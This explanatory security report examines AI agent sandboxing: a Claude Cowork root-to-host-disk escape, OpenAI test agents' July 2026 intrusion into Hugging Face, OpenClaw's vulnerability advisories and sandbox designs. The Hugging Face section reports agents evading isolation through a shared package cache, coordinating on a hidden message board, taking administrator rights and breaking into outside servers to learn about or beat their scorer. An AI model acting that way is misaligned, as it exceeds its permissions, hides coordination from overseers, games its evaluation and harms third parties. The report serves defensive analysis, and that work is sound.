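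Anthropic has described the sharing differently. In its engineering account of Cowork's first version, it lists the selected workspace and the `.claude` folder as mounted and adds that "nothing else on the host is visible". In October 2026, Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg wrote that the local version mapped in only the data that users had explicitly added (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). Both statements fit what an ordinary guest user could see, but not what the researchers report that root could see.

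### Whether SharedRoot is a vulnerability

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix. According to Mynavi News, in *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), the reason was that SharedRoot depends on a flaw in Linux, not Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix resolves it.

That is true of the demonstration, because without the kernel flaw the agent would have remained an ordinary user without access to the shared disk. Software companies also rely on many outside components and usually handle a known flaw in one by updating it.

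The researchers think an attacker could use another kernel flaw in place of this one. Yomtov argues that flaws of this kind regularly appear in the same part of Linux, and that any given copy of Linux probably always contains one. In his words, Anthropic is "structurally one bug behind, all the time". Updating the kernel closes one route to root access, but the disk remains in place for anyone who finds another.

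They mainly propose sharing only the folders that the user has connected, so that root access in the guest gains little. Failing that, they suggest making the share read-only, a much weaker fix because an agent could still read every key and document on the Mac. They also advise Anthropic to close off the kernel features that made the flaw reachable, and to prevent the folder-sharing helper service from running programs that a session could have altered.

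The researchers have the better argument about the design. The kernel flaw was in Linux, but Anthropic chose to share the whole disk. One reason to use a virtual machine is to contain code that has taken complete control of the guest. Anthropic treats that as a real possibility in its engineering post, which explains that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent became root in the guest. If the researchers are right about the shared disk, the limit on which files the agent could reach stopped working once the agent became root.

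Earlier in July, Anthropic had rejected another report, about Cowork on Windows, for a different reason. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how the company Armadin got Cowork's service to run commands as root in the virtual machine and to lift the network restrictions. Anthropic did not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the host. This reason is stronger, since a program running under the user's account can generally read the user's files without Cowork. It doesn't apply to SharedRoot, where the agent started inside the sandbox.

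### Cowork in the cloud

Cowork and its virtual machine now run on Anthropic's servers by default, so an agent that became root there would not have access to the user's disk. The Hacker News reports that this addresses the issue. It describes the flaw as patched at one point, but also reports that Anthropic issued no fix.

The move may not have been a response to SharedRoot. The Next Web places the new default after the report, but Collab365's *Claude Cowork now runs on web and phone with remote sessions* (2026) dates the first remote sessions to 7 July, 16 days before Accomplish AI published. The researchers had told Anthropic privately before then, so a connection is still possible. Rieseberg gives other reasons. Users disliked the local virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and performance, and their work stopped when they closed the laptop.

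The change protects only people whose sessions run in the cloud. Anthropic still offers local execution for existing desktop deployments. According to its help page *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, users can switch between the two modes in the settings, except in the newest version of the app, which has no local option. In July, The Hacker News described users who stayed with local execution as still exposed.

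When Cowork runs in the cloud, it saves users' sessions and files to their accounts on Anthropic's servers. Users therefore also rely on Anthropic to keep customers' data separate, as Asana and Writer had to. Rieseberg says each session gets its own sandbox and shares no state with others.

A cloud session can work with files on the user's computer while the desktop app is open. When the virtual machine needs a file, the app, which runs outside the sandbox, carries out the request on the user's machine. As long as the app checks every request against the folders the user has connected, an agent that takes over its virtual machine can reach only the files in those folders. If a check were missing, the agent could reach the rest of the disk from the cloud without becoming root.

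## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox with no direct internet access. The agents got around both limits mainly through a package service outside the sandboxes that all of them could use. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

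### The intended isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber requests, in order to measure what the models could do without them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents often need to install software packages, but containers weren't supposed to download them from the public internet. Instead, they used OpenAI's own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, a service that fetched packages for them and cached copies.

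This arrangement is sensible because one route to the internet is easier to guard than thousands. But every agent could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet. METR adds that the service isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

### Warnings from May onwards

Agents in training runs started leaving each other notes in Artifactory on 12 May, when one asked for a file missing from its task. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through it, and an internal team had seen signs of both the notes and the internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the agents' improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

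The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh installation, which erased the messages. It also blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and resumed the tests on 7 July. But the agents could still create entries that other agents could see, and they had a new message board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how significant the messages were, and that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

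### From the message board to Hugging Face

The times below are in UTC and come from OpenAI and METR:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first of the runs that METR studied begins |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches a public website |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent leaves the first message on the new Artifactory installation |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open |
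| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

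METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped on 12 July but suspects that an outside process ended their runs.

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

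### How long the intrusion lasted

Accounts of how long the intrusion lasted differ because some include the preparation. The forum user skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, just under four and a half days. In the same document, Hugging Face says the agents spent "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure".

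Both figures are right. The campaign lasted about four and a half days. The agents were inside Hugging Face for a little over half of that time, two days and nearly ten hours, counted from the first disclosure by a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July to the last recovered action. METR's longer period, 7 to 13 July, starts with the test runs.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged it. The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not whose agents they were or which model they used.

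OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this under 16 July, but OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's own network led its responders back to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and reported them to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory installation during its investigation.

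OpenAI identified its agents' role a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It announced this publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Two containers and one cache

Suppose agents A and B run in separate containers with separate disks and no network connection between them. A's disk holds the number 4096, which B isn't supposed to learn. Both are allowed to use the same package cache, where any user can add an entry and list the existing ones. If A adds an entry named "4096", B can read the number in the list. Neither agent has left its container, and both have used only the permissions they were given.

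Let W(a) be everything that agent a can change, and R(b) everything that agent b can observe. Agent a can send information to agent b whenever

W(a) ∩ R(b) ≠ ∅

that is, whenever at least one thing belongs to both sets. Separate containers take each agent's disk out of the other's sets, but the cache stays in both. A shared database, log or message store would have the same effect. OpenClaw's software can at least recognise and label a message that one session sends to another, whereas a package cache treats a message as just another entry.

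Agents that can download packages but not upload them may still be able to communicate with each other. Many caches store whatever a user requests, so a request also changes what other users can see. METR reports that the agents' first message board in the July runs used such requests.

A separate cache for each agent would remove this channel, but it would use more storage and be slower. OpenAI could also fill a shared cache in advance and prevent requests from changing it, but then a task would fail if it needed a package nobody had foreseen. Emptying the cache between runs also helps, because entries outlast the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights.

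The channel matters because it lets every agent use what any one of them finds. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a leaked password. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

if the agents search independently. Copies of one model probably look in similar places, so the real figure could be lower. Without a channel, only about one agent on average would have the password. With a shared message board, all 1,200 can have it within minutes.

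Something similar happened on 11 July. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server. Once another agent reproduced the method and posted it, participation rose to over 90%.

### A package service with internet access

OpenAI's limit on direct connections worked in at least one case. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

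Artifactory had previously unknown flaws that let agents direct its requests to places OpenAI hadn't intended. This made it a confused deputy, meaning the agents could in effect use its network access, which OpenAI's rules for the containers didn't restrict. Rules for outgoing traffic therefore have to cover the approved service as well as the sandbox. A package service that could contact only a few package registries would have given the agents much less access, whatever its flaws.

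JFrog has since released a new version of Artifactory, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counts eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in its release notes. Such fixes close the known routes to the internet but don't by themselves separate the agents from each other. OpenAI says that agents built the original message board in May with the credentials it had given them, without exploiting any vulnerability.

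### What the agents were after

According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible because the flag can't be retrieved through the named flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the targets. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the automated scorer to reject flags obtained this way, so they attacked Hugging Face to get past that check. METR understands that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

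METR concludes that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, since Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. It had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
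| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding or accessing the scorer was the primary motive for around 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or records for roughly 30.

OpenAI puts more weight on the second motive and describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Fortune (2026) also reports that they were looking for answers. Hugging Face has become more cautious on this point. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

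The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both reasons. I find METR's account more convincing because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution to steal. Still, METR's researchers had little time to check the classifications. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions.

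Neither motive involved a wish to damage Hugging Face. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but METR found that this very rarely limited what they did.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research containers off from Artifactory. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack.

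OpenAI's longer-term plan requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines, with network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster. These agents are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another program, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific work. OpenAI is also limiting a compromised program's ability to change its own network rules.

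OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read agents' reasoning and tool calls in more of its training and testing. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, an alert in June had already led responders to the message board and the run continued, so the rule about pausing may matter more than earlier detection.

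The plan is less specific about communication between agents. OpenAI will train models to interact more safely with other agents, and it will treat unauthorised coordination as a reason to escalate an incident. It also promises to isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes can still reach. OpenAI doesn't say whether each agent will get its own package store, or whether agents could leave traces for each other in the cached web service.

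### An attack without an outside attacker

The agents in this intrusion had ordinary test tasks, often impossible ones, and looked for other ways to pass. Nobody outside OpenAI gave them a harmful request, whereas many of the flaws in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code become dangerous through an outsider's prompt injection. Screening web pages and documents for prompt injection would not have stopped the first agent from probing Artifactory.

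Messages on the board later worked somewhat like prompt injection. Agents received assignments from other agents and, METR suggests, may have treated them as instructions. But the senders were also OpenAI's test agents, so a list of permitted senders that included OpenAI's own agents would not have blocked the messages.

This also changes how to judge a flaw's severity. Google downgraded the Antigravity findings partly because an attacker would first have to deceive a user or plant text in a repository. Neither step is necessary when the agent itself looks for flaws, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days.

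OpenAI points out that its products have safeguards that these tests lacked. In preliminary experiments, running agents with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product cut their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original rate. But 1% of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still be seven, and one agent was enough to find the credentials.

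## How common and how serious these flaws are

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into real servers, but for most of OpenClaw's flaws, the only public evidence is an advisory describing what an attacker could have done. Suwansathit and colleagues classified all 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

They sorted the advisories by the interface where the vulnerable operation takes place and by the stage of an attack at which someone could use it. They also read the code changes that fixed representative flaws, to see which check had been missing. A snapshot from February, with 190 advisories, shows how the totals grew:

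| Where the flaw lies | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Messages from chat channels | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch (carrying out the model's tool calls) | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 |
| Plug-ins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| The model's input | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 |
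| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The rows for tool dispatch, the container boundary and communication between agents are most relevant to isolation. Together they account for 109 advisories, or 23% of the total. Of the 39 advisories at the container boundary, 2 were critical and 14 were high-severity. Their combined share of 41% is close to the 45% at the gateway.

The 109 include flaws that have little to do with isolation. The paper's more detailed breakdown covers 30 advisories on files and processes, 17 on the sandbox and 10 on the browser. These counts match the February figures for tool dispatch and the container boundary, so they describe the smaller snapshot. Only 8 of the 30 file and process advisories were path traversals, and another 7 let a caller exhaust memory or other resources.

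Some isolation flaws are probably also missing from the 109. The table has a single advisory for communication between agents, yet in March alone OpenClaw's developers fixed at least five flaws in how subagents start or reach other sessions. The others must be under different headings, if the corpus includes them. It isn't obvious which heading suits them. NVD's *CVE-2026-32918 Detail* describes the flaw in the `session_status` tool as a sandbox escape, although the subagent never left its container. The flaw would fit equally well under tool dispatch or the gateway.

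### Trust checked separately at each call

The study's main finding is that OpenClaw checked trust separately in each layer and at each call. The clearest example is its adapters for 15 messaging platforms, which developers wrote independently. In 13 advisories, an adapter compared the owner's list of permitted senders with a name that senders can change, such as a display name, instead of their permanent account number. On Telegram, the developers considered matching by username a feature, so OpenClaw's automatic tests checked that it worked. The researchers argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13.

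Separate checks can also miss flaws that become serious when combined. Two parts of OpenClaw accepted any address as the gateway's and would send the access token to it. A third part let anyone with that token change the list of approved commands. Together, these flaws created a path from a model's tool call to running commands on the host, and no single check covered all of it. The developers restricted the accepted addresses and stopped anyone with the token from changing the list.

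The subagent advisories fit the finding well. OpenClaw's developers published three in eight days, one for each way a sandboxed session could start an unsandboxed child.

The 77 advisories on command rules fit the pattern less well, because OpenClaw already had a central check there, which wrongly relied on the text of a command. The researchers recommend a unified policy boundary that distinguishes requests from operators, agents and other sessions. This would help with forgotten checks, but a mistake in the boundary itself would affect every route. The paper gives no count of how many advisories follow the pattern, so the claim that it is dominant rests on the researchers' reading of the patches.

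### What the counts measure

The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February, about four a day. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of the month, more than 12 a day, and another 247 by mid-April, about five a day. The rate probably rose in late February because more people were looking for flaws or the project was publishing reports faster, not because the software had become more flawed.

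*ASTELD*, a classification of agent platforms (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), reports that OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub) within four days of taking its present name and had over 360,000 by late April. A less popular agent with the same flaws might get less attention and so have only a handful of advisories.

Li and colleagues cite public trackers with over 100 advisories and over 10 CVEs by April, and note that other summaries reach larger totals under different counting rules. Duplicates can also inflate a count. For example, a second advisory for CVE-2026-32048, the flaw that let a sandboxed session start an unsandboxed child, appeared on 21 March, and GitHub withdrew it as a duplicate six days later.

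Each project sets its own rules for which reports become advisories. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* asks for a working reproduction on a current version and an explanation of which documented boundary the flaw crosses. The developers say they need vetted reports because they receive so many findings from AI-generated scans. They offer no bounty, which may also affect who looks for flaws and who reports them. Anthropic closed the report about Claude Cowork's shared disk as "informative", so a count of Anthropic's fixes would leave it out.

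A company with a hosted agent can often fix a flaw on its own servers without publishing anything, so a long list of advisories can reflect openness as well as poor code. Advisories also don't show how many installations had the vulnerable settings, how many of those were attacked, or what the victims lost. Without these figures, nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the 470 advisories.

### Evidence of real attacks

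For many CVEs, the US cybersecurity agency CISA records whether it knows of exploitation or a public demonstration. On 24 March, it knew of neither for CVE-2026-32048, according to VulnCheck's record. The same was true in April for CVE-2026-41296, a sandbox escape that relied on a file changing after it was checked but before it was used (GCVE, 2026). For the canvas flaw, CISA noted a proof of concept but no attacks (GCVE, 2026).

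These entries are only weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaws. CISA assessed CVE-2026-32048 just three days after its CVE record appeared. OpenClaw also runs mostly on people's own machines, where there may be no security team to notice that an agent has read the wrong file.

The aggregator Exploit Intel reports that VulnCheck added one OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-25253, to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 19 February. The flaw let a malicious website hijack a user's connection to the gateway, so it wasn't a sandbox failure. The same Exploit Intel entry lists a statistical forecast of a 0.09% chance of exploitation, which suggests that a low forecast offers little reassurance.

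Attackers could also publish malicious skills, which was easier than escaping a sandbox. Skills are instruction files that teach an agent new tasks, and OpenClaw users can install them from a public marketplace. Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%, and that later reporting put the total at 1,184. Suwansathit and colleagues examined one that claimed to supply financial data. It led the agent to tell its owner to install an extra program that was malware. Because the owner ran the program instead of the agent, OpenClaw's restrictions on the agent's commands didn't apply. The number of malicious skills doesn't show how many people they harmed, but it is much stronger evidence of real attackers than an advisory about a missing check.

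Outside OpenClaw, the attacks on Langflow and the Hugging Face intrusion show that people and agents exploit flaws of this kind, but not how often.

### One flaw, scored from 6.9 to 9.9

Severity scores are meant to help people decide what to fix first. CVE-2026-32048 has received very different ones. GCVE's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026) reproduces GitHub's inputs, for which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25127 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives a score of 6.9. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-32048* (2026) lists two scores from VulnCheck, on different versions of the scale, and one from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the NVD database:

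| Input | GitHub | VulnCheck | VulnCheck | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the scale | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Attack complexity | Low | High | High | Low |
| Special conditions required | No | Yes | No such input | No such input |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None | Low | Low | Low |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | High | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | High | High | High |
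| Loss of availability | None | High | High | High |
| Damage beyond the vulnerable component | Low | None | No | Yes |
| Score | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 9.9 |

The two scores on version 3.1 are the easiest to compare, because they differ in only two inputs. That version calculates one number for how easy the attack is and another for how much damage it does. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of the two. If it spreads further, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08. It then rounds up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

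VulnCheck: 1.6 + 5.9 = 7.5

NIST: 1.08 × (3.1 + 6.0) ≈ 9.83, rounded up to 9.9

Changing only the attack complexity in VulnCheck's inputs would raise its score to 8.8, and changing only the reach of the damage would raise it to 8.5.

VulnCheck seems to have considered how unusual the vulnerable setup is when it rated complexity. But under the version 3.1 guidance, scorers should assume the software has that setup, which supports NIST's choice. Escaping from a confined environment to the host is also a standard example of damage that spreads. The 9.9 therefore seems right under the rules, but it applies to installations with the vulnerable settings, which most users probably didn't have.

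GitHub's score of 6.9 is harder to defend. GitHub rated the attack as the easiest possible, with no privileges needed, but as doing almost no damage. A child outside the sandbox could read the host's files and return them to its parent, which is surely a loss of confidentiality. The next day, GitHub (2026) rated the missing ACP check as high, although that flaw also let a sandboxed session start a child on the host. OSV (2026) lists the duplicate advisory for CVE-2026-32048 as high too.

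Severity ratings from other bodies vary further. In *#VU125108 Improper privilege management in OpenClaw* (2026), Cybersecurity Help rates the risk as low, although it assumes a high loss of confidentiality and integrity. Its scoring inputs also include the absence of any reported exploit.

The same uncertainty affects the study's totals. If its counts of 2 critical and 14 high-severity advisories at the container boundary rely on ratings like GitHub's, other scorers could easily have produced different counts. A company that fixes critical flaws within days and moderate ones within months would treat CVE-2026-32048 very differently depending on which database it used.

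### Whom a gateway is meant to protect

OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who logs in to a gateway as a trusted operator. Under their security policy, one gateway is not meant to separate users who distrust one another, and they recommend one user per machine. Colleagues at a company may share an agent, but anyone who can message it can steer it within its permissions.

Not supporting hostile users on one gateway is a reasonable limit for a personal assistant. Supporting them would require checking who owns every session, file and stored login, much as a hosted service must. Documenting the limit also lets a project with no money for bounties close reports about protections it never promised.

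The main objection is that a gateway can have an untrusted party on it even if its owner shares it with nobody. An agent that follows a prompt injection uses the owner's tools on behalf of whoever wrote the injection. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* similarly criticises the lack of an enforceable boundary between untrusted content and powerful tools. The company sells security products, but the objection doesn't rely on its authority.

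OpenClaw's developers describe the model in their policy as "not a trusted principal" and tell readers to assume that injected text can manipulate it. They reject reports that show only a successful prompt injection, but accept those where the agent then gets past a login, tool policy, sandbox or similar boundary. OpenClaw also published a version of the policy that excluded prompt injection attacks without that exception. Under the version with the exception, the subagent flaws clearly count as vulnerabilities.

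The disagreement is therefore mostly about installations without such a boundary. By default, OpenClaw leaves the sandbox off and lets agents run commands on the host without asking for approval. If a hostile web page gets such an agent to read its owner's private files, the agent has crossed no boundary that the developers recognise, so they would probably close the report. Failures of the sandbox get advisories, but the greater exposure of owners who leave it off doesn't add to the 470.

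The policy is least convincing on memory. The developers trust an agent's memory files because, they argue, anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator's boundary. But agents write to those files in their normal work, so if a manipulated agent is untrusted, what it saves for later sessions should be untrusted too.

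## How agents are sandboxed in practice

When an owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, the agent's commands run in a Docker container. Containers are one of four common kinds of sandbox, which differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a confined program can still use. Linux has several hundred system calls, which programs use to have the kernel open files, send data or start other programs. A flaw in the code that handles any of these calls may let a program take over the kernel, which also enforces the sandbox's limits.

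### From one process to a small virtual machine

The lightest kind of sandbox attaches restrictions to an ordinary process. On Linux, namespaces give the process its own view of the disk, the network and other running programs. A seccomp filter makes the kernel refuse certain system calls, and Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the disk. macOS has a comparable system called Seatbelt. Every process that a restricted process starts inherits its restrictions. According to *Sandbox execution*, an unofficial guide to how coding agents work, Codex's main process needs the network to contact OpenAI, but the commands it starts inherit a filter that stops them from opening connections.

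A process confined this way shares the host's kernel and usually most of its files. Little besides the command itself has to start, so the delay is small. Anthropic chose this approach for Claude Code to avoid the overhead of starting and managing a container.

A container relies on the same kernel features but has its own set of files. *An Updated Performance Comparison of Virtual Machines and Linux Containers* (Felter et al., IBM, 2015) found that Docker hardly slowed computing or memory use, though some of its network and storage options were slower. Because a container shares the host's kernel, a program inside it that exploits a kernel flaw can take over the host, unless the container's settings happen to block a system call the program needs.

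Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, handles most of the container's system calls itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker usually needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel. Young and colleagues found in *The True Cost of Containing* (2019) that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long under gVisor and that opening files could take 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles both, so current figures are probably better. Long calculations slow down little because they make few system calls, but installing packages can slow down much more because it opens thousands of files.

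Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, starts a small virtual machine, or microVM, with its own Linux kernel. Agache and colleagues, in *Firecracker* (2020), report that a microVM starts running its application within 125 milliseconds and that the virtual machine software uses less than 5 MB of extra memory per microVM. The startup delay hardly matters for an agent whose model takes seconds to write a reply.

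A flaw in the guest's kernel gives an attacker control of only the guest. The sandbox vendor Declaw demonstrated this with one kernel flaw in *Dirty Frag*. The flaw corrupted the kernel's in-memory copies of files. In the microVM, those copies belonged to the guest's kernel, so the attack couldn't reach the host. Vercel, a cloud company, runs agents' code in containers inside Firecracker microVMs. Its bug bounty excludes container escapes that reach only the guest, and it calls the container's namespaces "a developer-experience feature, not the security boundary".

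Firecracker still depends on KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Declaw wrote in May 2026 that only one escape from a KVM guest to its host had been publicly demonstrated. In July, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported a KVM flaw that let a guest gain root access to the host. On 3 October, Vercel's chief executive confirmed another KVM flaw, which a researcher had found through the company's bounty. Two days later, Vercel had not released a CVE number or patch details, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). A microVM is still the strongest of the four because it gives an attacker far less shared code to search for flaws, but like the others it needs prompt updates.

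In March 2026, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute published SandboxEscapeBench, a test of whether AI models can escape from containers. Frontier models escaped through common misconfigurations such as exposed Docker sockets but solved none of the kernel-level tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*. By July, OpenAI's test agents were using previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so it would be unwise to assume that newer models will fail the harder tasks.

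### What three products put inside

A strong sandbox protects the host only from what runs in it. The products differ in this more than in the technology:

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On | Off |
| Shell commands | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| File tools | Outside, under permission rules | Under separate rules | Inside |
| Subagents | Presumably the parent's limits | The parent's limits, unless configured otherwise | The target agent's settings, checked against the parent's |
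| MCP servers | Outside | Approval for calls marked as destructive | Presumably outside, with the gateway |
| Web access | Fetch tool outside | Search on OpenAI's servers | Browser in its own container, or on the host if the operator allows it |

The rows below the first describe each product with its sandbox turned on. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and every process they start. The built-in file and web tools run in the main Claude Code process and follow permission rules. These tools do not start arbitrary code, so path and domain rules are a reasonable way to control them. Local MCP servers and hooks, however, are separate programs with the user's full access, so a browser that the agent controls through a local MCP server also runs outside the sandbox.

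This division makes configuration mistakes easy. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, Claude's Read tool can still read it. The list of permitted domains doesn't limit the web fetch tool either. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime.

Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in the same way. Pirch and colleagues say such wrappers exist because it is difficult to add security to an existing agent. In all four agents they tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed untrusted input, so the access controls offer no protection if an attacker takes over the input-processing code. A wrapper puts the access check in a process that the agent can't modify.

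Codex turns its sandbox on by default, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists network access as off in its usual mode. On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt. On Linux, it used Landlock and seccomp in November 2025, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). By May 2026, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), it mounted the entire disk read-only with bubblewrap, a tool for setting up namespaces, and then made the workspace directories writable. Landlock had become the fallback. The newer design offers three network settings: no access, access only through a supervised proxy, or unrestricted access.

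Codex always asks for approval before an MCP call if the tool is labeled as destructive, so this safeguard relies on the tool's author to label it correctly. Firewalls on the customer's side may not cover MCP calls either. In OpenAI's service for hosted agents, the agent contacts some MCP servers from the customer's own environment, while OpenAI's service contacts remote ones. A firewall rule around the customer's sandbox can block only the calls made from the customer's environment.

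### When the sandbox gets in the way

If a command fails because the sandbox blocks something it needs, Claude Code's model can try to rerun it outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode, the user has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. A user who added a rule allowing a download tool, expecting it to run in the sandbox, may therefore have also allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

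*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, a poorly suited sandbox was one of the causes. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or access to the graphics processor, and repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to switch it off. The reports are complaints, so they show how failures happen but not how often.

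By default, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a package is missing. An administrator can make the program exit instead, and can also prevent it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Both settings make sense for an unattended agent, since nobody is there to notice a warning. An interactive user may reasonably prefer to allow retries, since the alternative is often to turn off the sandbox for the whole session.

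### Fresh environments and file lists

If the software creates a new environment for each session and deletes it afterwards, later sessions can't find files or run programs left by earlier ones. OpenClaw doesn't do this by default, because it uses one container per agent, but operators can choose one per session. Codex ends a sandboxed command if its parent process exits unexpectedly, so the command can't keep running unsupervised. Deleting a sandbox removes only what is inside it. The messages that OpenAI's test agents left in Artifactory outlasted the agents' containers because Artifactory was outside them.

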